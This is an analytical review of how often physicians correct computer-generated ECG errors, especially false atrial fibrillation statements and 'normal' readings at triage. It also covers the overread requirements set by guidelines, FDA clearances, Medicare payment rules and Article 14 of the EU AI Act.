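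Among first readers, cardiologists corrected 94% of the machine errors and non-specialists corrected 71%, a gap that would be expected from specialist training. Cardiologists who overread corrected only 72%, which is harder to explain. They left errors in place at more than four times the rate of cardiologists reading first, and did about as well as the non-specialists whose readings the overread is partly meant to back up.

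Anh and colleagues' explanation was that the overreader does not know the patient. A first reader can examine the patient and look at the bedside monitor, which could settle the rhythm when the P waves are faint. The experimental evidence supports this explanation only modestly, since a short case description improved residents' reading of arrhythmias by 3 percentage points. But a reader learns less from a few written lines than from examining the patient, and a cardiologist may have known the patient's rhythm for years.

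Rushed reading would produce the same gap. An overreader with a queue of tracings may spend well under a minute on each, while a cardiologist seeing a patient has a reason to spend longer on a doubtful one.

Anchoring could also contribute. Both groups could presumably see the machine statement, but a cardiologist at the bedside may already have an opinion about the rhythm from the pulse or the monitor before picking up the printout, whereas an overreader sees the program's text beside the tracing with no earlier opinion.

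By the time of the overread, the first reader may have treated the patient or sent them home, so a correction seems to matter less. The request or the notes may also mention atrial fibrillation because the first reader took it from the printout. The overreader would then see two apparently independent sources agree, although both came from the same program.

Anh and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because knowledge of the patient, time, the order in which information arrives and the stage of treatment all change together between the bedside and the reading queue. Because the tracings were not assigned at random, cardiologists acting as first readers may also have had easier ones, or patients whose normal rhythm was already well documented. Retrospective records seldom show how long an overreader looked at a tracing or whether they read the program's text first. The two kinds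 of correction may not be comparable, since an overreader corrects an error by editing the report, whereas a first reader can correct it by noting the right rhythm and treating the patient for it.

A trial could separate these explanations by giving cardiologists the same set of tracings under different conditions. If knowledge of the patient matters most, overreaders with access to the chart should catch up with the first readers. If haste is the cause, the correction rate should fall as the batch grows. If anchoring is the cause, the rate should rise when the computer's statement is hidden until the reader has written an impression. The remedy depends on the cause, since more time will not make up for missing information, and a link to the patient's chart is useful only to an overreader with time to open it.

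A more recent comparison suggests that the 72% was not unique to one group of overreaders. In *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm*, Smith, Rapin and colleagues (2019) started with 24,123 consecutive ECGs. Veritas, a conventional program, had read all of them, and physicians had overread its statements. A new neural network also read them. At least one of the two programs reported atrial fibrillation on 858 tracings, and experts reread a random sample of 500 of these.

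Veritas was right about atrial fibrillation on 80.2% of the 500 tracings, and the final report, after the physician's overread, was right on 90.0%. Where Veritas was wrong, the final report was right only 62% of the time, with a margin of error from 52% to 71%. The published percentages correspond to about 99 errors by the program, of which physicians corrected about 61 and left about 38. A final accuracy of 90.0% means that 50 reports were still wrong, so physicians must have changed a correct reading to an incorrect one on the other 12.

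The overread therefore halved the number of errors, though it introduced about one new error for every five it removed. The overreaders changed about 3% of the correct readings to wrong ones, a far smaller share than the one calculated from Tsai's residents.

Smith has described the 62% elsewhere as evidence that the program's statement misled the physicians. The statement may have misled them, but the figure alone doesn't show it. The physicians never read the tracings without the statement, so nobody knows how many they would have misread unaided.

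### Family doctors in southern Sweden

Lindow and colleagues used the method in primary care, where a cardiologist is rarely available. The 31 health centres they studied recorded 15,799 ECGs from 13,011 people in six months. The program reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 patients, whose average age was 78, and was wrong in 89 of them (9%).

Most of these 89 people had not come in about their heart rhythm. About half were at a scheduled check-up for a condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes, 14% had chest pain and 13% were short of breath. Only 3% reported palpitations. A family doctor seeing such patients often has no prior suspicion of an arrhythmia to check the printout against.

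The researchers found the doctor's own interpretation in the records of 77 of the 89 patients. Doctors had corrected the program's error in 41 of these cases (53%) and accepted it in 36 (47%). The record or the interpretation was missing for the other 12 patients, so the true correction rate could be anywhere from 46% to 60%.

In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist for an opinion, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time. If those nine were all among the 77, the family doctors working alone corrected 32 of 68 errors, slightly less than half. The cardiologists' perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because a doctor who seeks a second opinion already has doubts and probably mentions them. It is still similar to the 94% correction rate that Anh and colleagues found among cardiologists treating their own patients. In both situations, the cardiologist was answering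 a question about a particular person.

The uncorrected errors led to treatment, referrals and tests. Twelve patients started a blood thinner they did not need, one received a beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart) and another received digoxin, which is also used to control a fast heart rate. Doctors sent ten patients to an emergency department and five to an outpatient internal medicine clinic. They referred one patient for cardioversion (restoring sinus rhythm, usually with an electric shock), although this patient did not have the arrhythmia. Five patients had a heart ultrasound, three wore a portable ECG recorder and one had an exercise test.

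Lindow and colleagues excluded a treatment or referral if the record gave any other reason for it, so these counts are probably too low. Twelve blood thinners wrongly started in six months is about 24 a year in a region of roughly 200,000 inhabitants. Because the number is small, another half-year might easily have produced half or twice as many.

Sweden refers every patient who starts a blood thinner to an anticoagulation service that supervises the treatment. Five of the twelve patients received the correct ECG diagnosis during follow-up or from that service. Lindow and colleagues proposed that physicians highly skilled at reading ECGs should formally overread them at the service. The ECG would then be checked when the diagnosis leads to a prescription, and the overreaders would have far fewer tracings to read. This would not help patients whose atrial fibrillation the program had missed,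 because they would never reach the service.

53% is not especially low compared with how doctors perform in experiments. Lindow and colleagues point out that Hillson's trial in Minnesota included two tracings with wrong computer rhythm statements, and only 24% and 10% of the physicians corrected them. Two tracings are too few for a firm comparison, and they may have been unusually difficult.

### Errors that the sampling leaves out

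Researchers who collect only ECGs on which a program reported atrial fibrillation can find its false alarms but not the cases it missed. Finding missed cases requires rereading the tracings that the program labelled as something else, which takes far more work.

In *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists in Daegu, South Korea, reread 10,279 consecutive ECGs from the summer of 2010. In 1,057 of them, the patient had atrial fibrillation, the program reported it, or both. The program was right on 840 of these (79.5%), falsely reported atrial fibrillation on 98, and missed it on 119.

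A researcher who collected only the tracings the program marked positive would have found 98 errors in 938 tracings (10%) and concluded that the program performed about as well as the one in Sweden. The researcher would not have found the 119 cases the program missed, which made up 55% of all its errors on this rhythm.

The share of errors that are missed cases varies with the setting. Smith and colleagues also had experts read a separate set of 1,473 randomly selected ECGs, 39 of which showed atrial fibrillation. Judging by the published sensitivity and specificity, Veritas missed about 5 of these and raised about 19 false alarms. In a second paper in the Japanese Journal of Electrocardiology (2021), Katoh's Japanese task force analysed 62 missed cases and 83 false alarms. Across the settings, missed cases made up between about a fifth and just over half of the errors, which is too many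 to ignore in any of them.

Bae and colleagues found that physicians in Daegu had left 17 of the 217 errors (7.8%) uncorrected, with no serious consequences for the patients. This implies a correction rate of 92%, but Lindow and colleagues quote it as 85%. Both figures could be right if 15 of the 17 uncorrected errors were among the 98 false alarms, because physicians would then have corrected 85% of the false alarms. They would have failed to correct only 2 of the 119 missed cases.

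That result, if the reconstruction is right, is encouraging and somewhat surprising. When the program misses atrial fibrillation, physicians have no atrial fibrillation statement to anchor on, but they also have nothing to prompt a second look. The most likely explanation is that many of these patients were already known to have the condition, so their physicians did not need the program to detect it. Physicians would not have that advantage with a patient whose atrial fibrillation is new.

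| Study | Who checked the program | Errors checked | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | First readers of all kinds | False alarms in 382 patients | 76% |
| Anh and colleagues | Cardiologists as first readers | False alarms, same ECGs | 94% |
| Anh and colleagues | Other first readers | False alarms, same ECGs | 71% |
| Anh and colleagues | Overreading cardiologists | False alarms, same ECGs | 72% |
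| Bae and colleagues | Hospital physicians | 217 false alarms and missed cases | 92% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Family doctors | False alarms in 77 patients | 53% |
| Smith and colleagues | Overreading physicians | About 99 wrong statements | 62% |

Training explains some of this range, but the samples also differ in other ways. Each came from a single centre, region or system, and most used one manufacturer's program. Some programs make mistakes that are easy to see, and readers will correct more of those. Bogun and colleagues counted patients, while Smith and colleagues counted tracings.

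The reference readings also have a weakness that probably makes the programs look slightly better than they are. Every tracing in the American and Swedish samples was labelled "atrial fibrillation" or "atrial flutter", and the people who reread them must have known this, because they had chosen the tracings by that label. The label could therefore have influenced them as well as the physicians they were checking. In Sweden, the third and most specialised reader saw only the tracings that the first two had rejected, so a false label that both accepted counted as correct.

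Patient records are an imperfect guide to what a physician thought. If a chart repeats a computer's incorrect reading of atrial fibrillation, the physician may have copied the printout without looking at the tracing, or may have studied the tracing and made the same mistake independently. Only the first is automation bias, but the correction rate is the same in both cases.

*I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes a missed case, which a sample of positive statements can't include. The program reported sinus rhythm with a minor T-wave abnormality in a patient hospitalized with sepsis. Smith, an emergency physician who was looking through tracings on the hospital's system, noticed regular upright atrial waves in lead V1, three for every QRS complex, and diagnosed a slow atrial flutter. He telephoned the physician in charge, who ordered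 another ECG. By the time Smith opened the new ECG, another physician had overread it as sinus rhythm, in agreement with the program. A later recording showed atrial fibrillation, and the patient received a new diagnosis.

Ken Grauer thought the first rhythm was more likely an atrial tachycardia, a fast regular rhythm from a single spot in the atria, but he agreed that it wasn't sinus rhythm. Smith attributed the overreader's mistake to the program, which is plausible but unproven. A specialist found the case by chance while browsing, and no count includes patients whose ECGs nobody reopens.

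### Newer record studies

Researchers have added little since the Swedish study, and the newer work is harder to interpret. *Erroneous electrocardiographic interpretations and its clinical implications* (2023) covers an American emergency department from May 2020 to May 2021. A cardiologist specialising in heart rhythm screened 4,969 ECGs with a confirmed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, extra atrial beats, a conduction delay, or a sinus rhythm that was too fast or too slow. Of these, 101 (2.0%) had been misinterpreted. Atrial fibrillation accounted for 59 of the errors (58.4%), which is 2.6% of the 2,282 ECGs with that diagnosis.

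The low rate is not directly comparable with the 9% in Sweden or the 19% that Bogun and colleagues found. If "confirmed" here means that a physician had signed the report, the 101 errors are those that remained after the overread, and the researchers did not count how many the overreaders had corrected. A final error rate of 2.6% among atrial fibrillation reports would be good, but the published figures do not show whether the program or the overread was responsible.

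The errors had consequences even after confirmation. Among the patients with a misinterpreted ECG, 19.8% inappropriately received a beta-blocker, 7.9% an antiarrhythmic drug and 6.9% a blood thinner. Emergency staff called in a cardiologist for 41.6% of them. The researchers counted those consultations as wasted resources, and in one sense they were. But in Sweden the consultation corrected the diagnosis, so some of the resources used because of a wrong statement go toward catching the error.

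*Consult requests by emergency department (ED) or medical teams* (Stoneman, Colbert and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem from the specialists' side. Over six months at Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, a specialist cardiology nurse reviewed the ECGs behind 21 consultation requests. In 19 cases, the program had falsely reported atrial fibrillation and the referring clinicians had believed it. The nurse also found two cases of atrial flutter that the program had missed in patients referred for other reasons. These figures imply that every request about atrial fibrillation rested on an error, which is hard to believe of a busy hospital. Clinicians probably manage clear cases without asking, so the sample gives no error rate.

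Cardiologists in Singapore reported a similar pattern in *Rhythmic chaos* (Wang, Seow and colleagues, 2017). They wrote that cardiologists often receive referrals for atrial fibrillation that turns out to be a computer misdiagnosis, and described three such patients. They warned that some people may have taken blood thinners for an arrhythmia they never had. Case reports like these show that the error happens, but not how often.

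### How often patients come to harm

The main evidence against worrying too much about these errors predates the first of these record studies. The review *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (Salerno and colleagues, 2003) found that physicians and programs often misread ECGs, but that adverse outcomes for patients were infrequent when they did.

This is plausible because many reading errors concern findings that don't affect treatment, such as the exact description of an extra beat. Physicians also rarely act on an ECG alone, and symptoms, blood tests or a repeat recording can lead them to reject a wrong interpretation. Bae and colleagues also found no serious consequences, and none of the twelve Swedish patients who took an unnecessary blood thinner had a major bleed.

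However, an adverse outcome is the last step in a sequence, and each step involves fewer patients than the one before. A program prints a wrong statement, a physician accepts it, the patient receives an unnecessary drug, and some of those patients bleed. Bogun and colleagues measured the first three steps, while the review's conclusion concerns the last. For the middle of the sequence, *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* cites Breen and colleagues, who reported major errors in up to 33% of ECG interpretations and inappropriate care in up to 11%. These figures are consistent with the review, because many patients can receive the wrong care without visible harm.

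The record studies are also far too small to detect bleeding. Lindow and colleagues put the rate of major bleeding on blood thinners at 2.9 to 4.3 for every 100 patients treated for a year. At that rate, twelve patients would be expected to have about 0.35 to 0.5 bleeds in a year, so finding none was the most likely result even if the drug was as dangerous to them as to other patients. No bleeds among twelve patients is compatible with a true risk of up to about 22%. Adding all 39 patients who received inappropriate treatment in Bogun and colleagues' study, some of whom may have received only other drugs, would raise the expected number to at most about two bleeds a year. Measuring the harm with any precision would require several hundred wrongly treated patients.

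Patients who have atrial fibrillation accept the risk of bleeding from blood thinners in exchange for fewer strokes. Patients with a false diagnosis face the same risk without the benefit, so even a small number of bleeds among them is unjustified harm. The misdiagnosed patients in the 2023 study were on average 77, and 83% had high blood pressure. Age and high blood pressure both favour prescribing a blood thinner once a physician diagnoses atrial fibrillation, so a false diagnosis is particularly likely to lead to treatment in these patients.

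The review's word "infrequent" also depends on which outcomes researchers could link to an ECG. Salerno and colleagues collected outcomes whenever possible, but a bleed in a patient with a false diagnosis looks like an ordinary complication of treatment, so the hospital has no reason to review the ECG. A stroke in a patient whose atrial fibrillation the program missed may come years later at another hospital. The physicians there would probably find the arrhythmia and record it as new unless they looked up the old ECG. Salerno and colleagues called for research on how to build and maintain reading skills based on patient outcomes. Since then, record studies have followed false diagnoses as far as the prescription, and hardly any have followed missed diagnoses.

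## What guidelines, device rules and payment ask of the overreader

Cardiologists who overread ECGs left 28% of the false atrial fibrillation statements in place. Cardiology societies recommend overreading, manufacturers assume it in their instructions, and Medicare, the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over, pays for it. All of them expect a physician to check the program. Most don't specify how soon or with what information, and their documents set no minimum for the share of errors the check should catch.

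### The societies' recommendation

In their 2007 statement for the American cardiology societies, Kligfield and colleagues called computer interpretation an adjunct to the physician reading the ECG and recommended that physicians overread every computer-based report. They thought programs were improving but still did worse than expert readers on individual diagnoses, as a review of 13 reports had found. The same review found that a program could help less expert readers.

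This evidence supports a check by an expert much more strongly than a check by any physician, which is all the recommendation requires. A physician who reads less accurately than the program, like Goodacre's junior doctors, could follow the recommendation and still make the final report worse.

The recommendation sets no deadline and does not specify whether the treating physician's own reading counts as the overread or a second physician must also read the ECG. It does not cover access to the patient's chart either, but Kligfield and colleagues wanted trained observers to compare each ECG with the patient's earlier ones, even if the program makes its own comparison. An overreader who follows this advice therefore needs at least the old tracings.

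Licensing bodies can decide who may read ECGs. Corabian (2002) reported in *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* that physicians in Alberta other than cardiologists and paediatric cardiologists had to pass an examination before they could interpret ECGs. Such an examination tests skill once and can't show how carefully a physician reads the two-hundredth tracing in a queue.

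### What manufacturers tell the regulator

In the United States an ECG program is a medical device, and its maker needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker files a notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the program is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA clears the program for the intended use stated in the notification.

GE Medical Systems' *510(k) Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2006) for 12SL, the program that Poon and colleagues tested in New York, says that "Interpretation by the product is then confirmed, edited, or deleted by the physician." GE wrote this as a description of what happens to every tracing. The sentence was unchanged in the next clearance, according to *12SL ECG Analysis Program* (2010), a copy of the FDA record republished by the firm Innolitics. By 2015, GE had changed the wording to say that the interpretation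 "may then be confirmed, edited, or deleted", according to Innolitics' *12SL ECG Analysis Program* (2015).

The new wording makes a routine step optional. This may be only a drafting change, and the record contains no reason for it. But the new wording fits hospital practice better, since a first reader often acts on an unconfirmed ECG.

FDA cleared 12SL without a test of the physician's overread. In 2015 GE compared 12SL with its own 2010 version and listed a risk analysis, requirements reviews and software tests, but no clinical studies, because FDA did not require any. In its letter, FDA reminded GE of its duties on labelling, manufacturing quality and adverse event reporting. These duties fall on the manufacturer, so a hospital that never overreads its tracings breaks none of them, although GE, in describing the product, assumes or at least allows for an overread. GE's intended use also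 covers ambulances and patients' homes, where there may be no physician to confirm the printout before somebody acts on it.

Other companies used stricter wording. Mortara's 2009 clearance for its ELI 350 machine, in the copy from Innolitics (2009), describes the interpretations as "only significant when used in conjunction with a physician over-read" and with all other relevant patient data. Taken literally, this means an unconfirmed interpretation has no significance, yet a machine of this type prints one while the patient is still there.

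According to Innolitics, the manufacturer of another program, CorScreen, required a qualified physician to reassess all of the program's measurements and ruled out giving drugs based on its statements alone. A physician who reassessed every measurement would lose much of the time that computer interpretation saves. The company also excluded pacemaker patients from automatic interpretation, which is sensible because programs often misread paced tracings.

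The European version of AliveCor's *Instructions for Use for Kardia 12L System* goes further, calling the automated results provisional and telling users not to act on them until a qualified physician has reviewed them. The physician must be able to read the ECG independently and in the context of the patient's condition. By that standard, an overread the next morning comes too late for a patient treated overnight based on the automated results.

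The patient's condition matters even if the program reads the tracing perfectly, because an ECG can be normal during a heart attack. GE HealthCare's *Quick Reference Guide* (2022) cites a study of 391,208 patients with an acute heart attack, 30,759 of whom (7.9%) had a normal first ECG in the emergency department. An overreader who sees only such a tracing will correctly confirm "normal ECG", while a physician who has heard the patient describe crushing chest pain will keep looking for a cause. GE HealthCare therefore wants a physician to review every ECG in the context of the patient, which few overreaders can do from an archive queue.

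Warnings like these also protect the manufacturer, because they assign the final decision to someone else. They help patients only if hospitals arrange for a qualified person to read the ECG in time, and that person need not be a physician. GE Healthcare's *510(k) Premarket Notification Submission* for EK12, a program that analyses previously recorded ECGs, lists trained ECG technicians at independent testing facilities among the professionals who may review the program's reports.

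FDA now has a separate category for programs that do not draft a report. One of them, Viz HCM, searches ordinary twelve-lead ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, and notifies a clinician when it finds them. According to FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN230003)*, it runs in parallel with the standard of care and independently of it. On 7 April 2026, FDA (2026) cleared a program from Anumana in the same category for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which deposits of abnormal protein stiffen the heart. According to Innolitics' *ECG-AI Cardiac Amyloidosis (CA) 12-Lead Algorithm (1040)*, neither program is meant for stand-alone diagnosis, and Viz HCM is not meant for patients with pacemakers or for ruling out the disease.

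A notification gives the overreader no text to confirm, edit or delete. The clinician can follow it up or ignore it, and is not supposed to take its absence as reassurance. This removes one way of anchoring the report, but busy readers may well treat the lack of a notification as a negative result, regardless of the label.

Programs that do produce an interpretation still carry the older wording. In December 2025, FDA cleared a program for longer recordings from devices that patients wear at home. Its automated results are "not intended to be the sole means of diagnosis", according to the record copied in Innolitics' *AccurECG Analysis System v2.0* (2025). DeepRhythmAI, a neural-network program for similar recordings, provides its results "on an advisory basis only", also according to Innolitics.

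### What Medicare pays for

American physicians can bill for reading an ECG separately from recording it. AAPC's *Require More Than 'ECG Normal' for Report* (2010), an article for billing staff, gives the code for reading as 93010, "interpretation and report only". According to *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), Medicare pays for the review and interpretation of ECGs only if a physician does it. Medicare also covers computer analysis, under the same conditions as other ECG services. It therefore doesn't pay the physician's fee for a program's statement until a physician adopts it.

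Medicare has not always paid this fee separately. Separate payment probably ended with the 1990 U.S. budget law, which included a section on the interpretation of electrocardiograms. It had ended by February 1993, when members of both parties sponsored a bill to "reestablish" it for ECGs ordered or performed during an office visit or consultation, as described in ProPublica's *Medicare EKG Payment Restoration Act of 1993* (1993). That August, Congress passed a budget law that restored separate payment and removed the value of ECG readings from the fees for visits and consultations.

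When the visit fee includes the reading, a physician earns the same for reading the ECG carefully, glancing at it or not reading it at all. A separate fee pays for a written report, which an insurer can inspect, but it also rewards ordering more ECGs. When Medicare revised its emergency-room rules, radiologists similarly warned that emergency physicians would order needless X-rays if they could bill for reading them, and Medicare officials asked for evidence.

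Medicare pays separately for an "interpretation and report" of an electrocardiogram but not for a "review". Under the CMS claims manual, a chart note such as "EKG-normal" counts as a review, which the emergency visit fee already covers. A billable report must resemble one a specialist would write, and it should address the findings, the relevant clinical issues and earlier tracings when available.

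To help its members meet this standard, the American College of Emergency Physicians lists possible elements in its *X-Ray EKG FAQ*: rhythm, rate, axis (the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity), intervals, changes in particular segments and a comparison with earlier ECGs. Some Medicare contractors, the companies that process the claims, have wanted at least three of seven such elements, according to AAPC's *What Does Separately Identifiable Mean*.

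Requiring three elements is a weak test of physician review when a computer writes the first draft. The printout already supplies the rate, the rhythm and the main intervals, so a physician who signs it unread could submit a report that looks complete. The contractor cannot tell from the text whether anyone looked for P waves. Priority Health's *ECG interpretation* notes that one Medicare contractor, Wisconsin Physicians Service, has addressed the documentation of interpretations made from computer-generated reports. The manual's requirement to address relevant clinical issues is a better safeguard because the program usually cannot supply them, but it is also the hardest requirement for an overreader without the chart to meet.

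### The emergency physician or the cardiologist

Both the emergency physician and the overreading cardiologist could bill for an emergency department ECG. Medicare's rule for choosing between them took effect on 1 January 1996. ACEP's *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations* reprints the rule with the objections to it and the officials' answers.

Emergency physicians argued that it was unethical to withhold payment from the people who made life-saving decisions based on these readings. Cardiologists argued that they were better trained. Medicare officials declined to rank the specialties because they found no legal basis for restricting ECG interpretation to board-certified cardiologists. They decided that Medicare would normally pay for one interpretation, the one that contributed directly to the patient's diagnosis and treatment. A cardiologist could qualify for payment by giving the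 emergency physician an oral report at the time and writing it up afterwards.

Medicare also had to define "at the time". Some radiologists wanted credit for any reading within 12 to 24 hours. Medicare refused, distinguishing readings made during treatment from those made "hours or days" after the patient had gone home. Hospitals could continue these later readings, but Medicare might class the hospital's "official interpretation" as quality control, a service to the hospital rather than the patient. The hospital would then have to fund it from its general payments.

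This principle is clear and sensible, since a late reading can do less good. But the rule pays for only one reader, while the safety argument depends on two. If an emergency physician and an overreader each corrected about 70% of false statements, and their misses were unrelated, fewer than one error in ten would get past both. Their misses are surely related, because both see the same printout and struggle with the same faint P waves, so the real gain is smaller but probably still worth having. Under this rule, the second reader may not be paid for providing it.

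One commenter proposed separate billing codes for the emergency reading and the overread, with the payment divided between them. Medicare suggested raising the idea with the panel that maintains the billing codes. It also rejected a simple split of the fee, because a contractor processing the first claim could not know whether a second would arrive. Separate codes would have produced a record of how many tracings received a timely reading, a later one or both.

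Medicare does pay for a second reading in unusual circumstances, such as when a doubtful finding needs another physician's expertise or the second reading changes the diagnosis. In CMS's example, Medicare pays both an emergency physician who correctly finds no pneumonia on a chest X-ray and a radiologist who then finds a possible tumour. Applied to ECGs, this exception would pay an overreader for catching something the first reader missed, which is the closest these rules come to paying for a correction. It applies only if the emergency physician has also billed.

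### Paying for a late signature

Palmetto GBA's *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020), a notice from a Medicare contractor, restates the aim of paying for the interpretation used to diagnose and treat the patient. When only one claim arrives, however, the CMS manual tells contractors to presume that it is for a service to the patient and not for quality control, so in practice they do not apply that principle.

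The manual illustrates this with another X-ray. A physician reads a patient's film on 1 January, treats the patient and sends them home. The radiologist's claim is dated 3 January, and the contractor pays it without asking whether the reading played any part in the treatment. The same rule applies to ECGs. If the emergency physician writes "EKG-normal" and doesn't bill, the cardiologist who signs a full report two days later collects the whole fee.

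The physician whose judgement determined the treatment may earn nothing beyond the visit fee, while the overreader's payment depends on producing a complete written interpretation. That payment is the same whether the overreader corrects the machine statement or leaves a serious error in it.

The fee also rewards speed. At the reading times that Grauer and colleagues gave, a cardiologist would read about 37 tracings an hour unaided and between 74 and 148 with the computer's help, and hourly income would rise in proportion. The incentive is limited because a hospital records a fixed number of ECGs, so a faster reader finishes earlier but has no extra tracings to bill for. Cardiologists also have their reputation and the risk of a lawsuit to consider. The fee does not reward a careful check over a careless one, but to show that it makes overreaders careless, researchers would need to compare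 correction rates between physicians who receive the fee and those on a salary.

The delay before the overread matters as much as the care taken with it. The twelve-hour average in the 1972 federal report dates from before hospitals had electronic archives. The comments on the 1996 rule describe X-ray practice at a few hospitals, where a specialist came in at once for the most serious cases and read the rest the next morning. Medicare's two-day example is hypothetical.

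Researchers could get a current estimate from claims by comparing the date of the emergency visit with the date on the cardiologist's claim. Claims would miss the ECGs that nobody overread, since an unconfirmed ECG produces no claim for an interpretation. A hospital could count those in its own archive, and could also check when each of the other reports was signed and whether the patient had already left.

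### The European rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

Overreaders have long been able to override the computer's reading of an ECG, and they could have deleted every false atrial fibrillation statement they signed. They seem to have lacked time, knowledge of the patient, or a reason to doubt the printout. A duty to keep them aware of automation bias may help give them a reason to doubt, but a cardiologist who spends half a minute on each tracing can know about the bias and still have no chance to act on it. Article 14, like the American documents, sets no correction rate for human overseers to reach.

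These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need approval under EU safety law, including medical devices. Even then, older ECG programs may fall outside the Act, because it does not treat software that only carries out rules written by people as AI. Article 14 could then cover a hospital's new neural network but not the conventional program whose statements its cardiologists have been signing for decades.

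## Whether an ECG the machine calls normal needs immediate review

Most of the bodies that want a physician to check the machine statement set no deadline, but for emergency department patients with chest pain, American guidelines recommend that a physician read the ECG within ten minutes of arrival. The tracing may show an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack that usually calls for immediate reopening of a blocked coronary artery. A technician or nurse records the ECG at triage and shows it to a physician, who is often treating another patient.

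Soares, Price and colleagues report in *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* that emergency physicians are interrupted 5 to 15 times an hour. Several research groups have therefore asked whether physician review can wait when the program prints "normal ECG". Some British hospitals no longer require a clinician to read these tracings at triage.

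### Studies of machine-normal tracings

Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, collected all 855 triage ECGs that the University of North Carolina recorded over 16 weeks. GE's 12SL program called 222 of them (26%) normal, and a cardiologist's final reading differed on 13. Two emergency physicians who did not know the purpose of the study judged whether any of the 13 would change the patient's care at triage. One thought a single tracing would and wrote "bed immediately", but the other did not think that tracing would change care.

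The negative predictive value (the share of "normal" statements that are right) was 99%, with a margin of error from 97% to 99%. Hughes and colleagues concluded that skipping the physician's review might be a safe way to reduce interruptions. But they defined a miss by physicians' judgment of the tracing, not by what later happened to the patient.

*Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023), the largest later study, examined 2,275 tracings from a Massachusetts hospital that the same program had called "normal" or "otherwise normal". The program uses "otherwise normal" for findings such as a slow but regular rhythm. Cardiologists disagreed with 74 of these interpretations but read none of the tracings as a STEMI. No patient received a final diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions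 that includes heart attacks. However, an emergency physician had looked at every tracing immediately, so the study did not test what happens without immediate review. The researchers also did not follow patients after the visit, and 98.6% of the patients went home.

In Quebec, Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues found three patients among 1,051 whose care changed despite a "normal" computer interpretation (*Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*, 2024). Two went urgently to the catheterisation laboratory. The third went to the resuscitation area and had a coronary angiogram the next day.

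Other studies reported far more disagreement. According to Clay Smith's summary of a 2022 study by Winters and colleagues, cardiologists' readings differed from the program's in a clinically significant way on 60 of 989 "normal" tracings. Just over a third of those 60 patients were admitted to hospital. In *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal* (2021), Tabner, Jones and colleagues showed two emergency physicians 40 "normal" tracings from patients without chest pain. At least one of the two wanted a change in triage for 48% of the tracings. In *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol* (2025), Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues tested a different manufacturer's machine in north-west England.

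| Study | "Normal" tracings | What counted as a miss | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | Cardiologist read a STEMI | 0 |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | Relevant change in the patient's care | 3 (0.3%) |
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | Emergency physician would change triage, after a cardiologist disagreed | 1 (0.5%) |
| Stanley and colleagues | 153 | Neither of two cardiologists agreed with "normal" | 9 (5.9%) |
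| Winters and colleagues | 989 | Clinically significant difference in the cardiologist's reading | 60 (6.1%) |
| Tabner and colleagues | 40 | At least one of two emergency physicians would change triage | 19 (48%) |

Much of this range comes from differences in how the studies define a miss. Tabner's physicians agreed on the need for a change in only 13% of cases, and some of the changes they wanted were as minor as looking up an old ECG. Stanley and colleagues counted a "normal" statement as correct if either cardiologist agreed with it. Both cardiologists agreed on only 69.3%, and neither had seen the machine's interpretation.

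### Blocked arteries on "normal" tracings

In the 2019 article *Emergency physicians should be shown all triage ECGs*, Litell, Meyers and Smith argued against skipping immediate review of ECGs that the computer calls normal. The case for review rests on patients who had a blocked coronary artery when the program called their ECG normal. Smith, who edits Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, had published nearly 40 such cases by the time of Kusterbeck's report, *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*.

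These physicians argue that a blocked artery often fails to raise the ST segment enough to meet the criteria for a STEMI. They look for smaller signs, such as an ST segment that is slightly raised in some leads and lowered in the opposite ones, or T waves too large for their QRS complexes. McLaren (2022), an emergency physician, writes that programs are built around the STEMI criteria and can therefore call these tracings normal.

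One of McLaren's patients was a previously healthy 50-year-old with chest pain on exertion. The program called the ECG normal, and the clinicians also missed the signs and waited for blood tests. The patient went 22 hours without treatment for a 99% blockage in the artery that supplies the front of the heart, and left hospital with weakened heart muscle. An immediate reading can help such a patient only if the reader recognises the signs.

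McLaren describes a better outcome for another 50-year-old in *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG. Wait for troponin*. The emergency physician saw the "normal" tracing at once, recognised a blockage and called the catheterisation team. The first test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, was normal, but a later result was about 150 times the upper limit. Waiting for blood tests would have delayed treatment.

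Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"*, assembled 42 proven cases, mostly from Smith's blog. The program had called the first ECG normal in 37 of them. It labeled four tracings in the series "normal" even though they met the STEMI criteria, so it sometimes fails to apply its own criteria.

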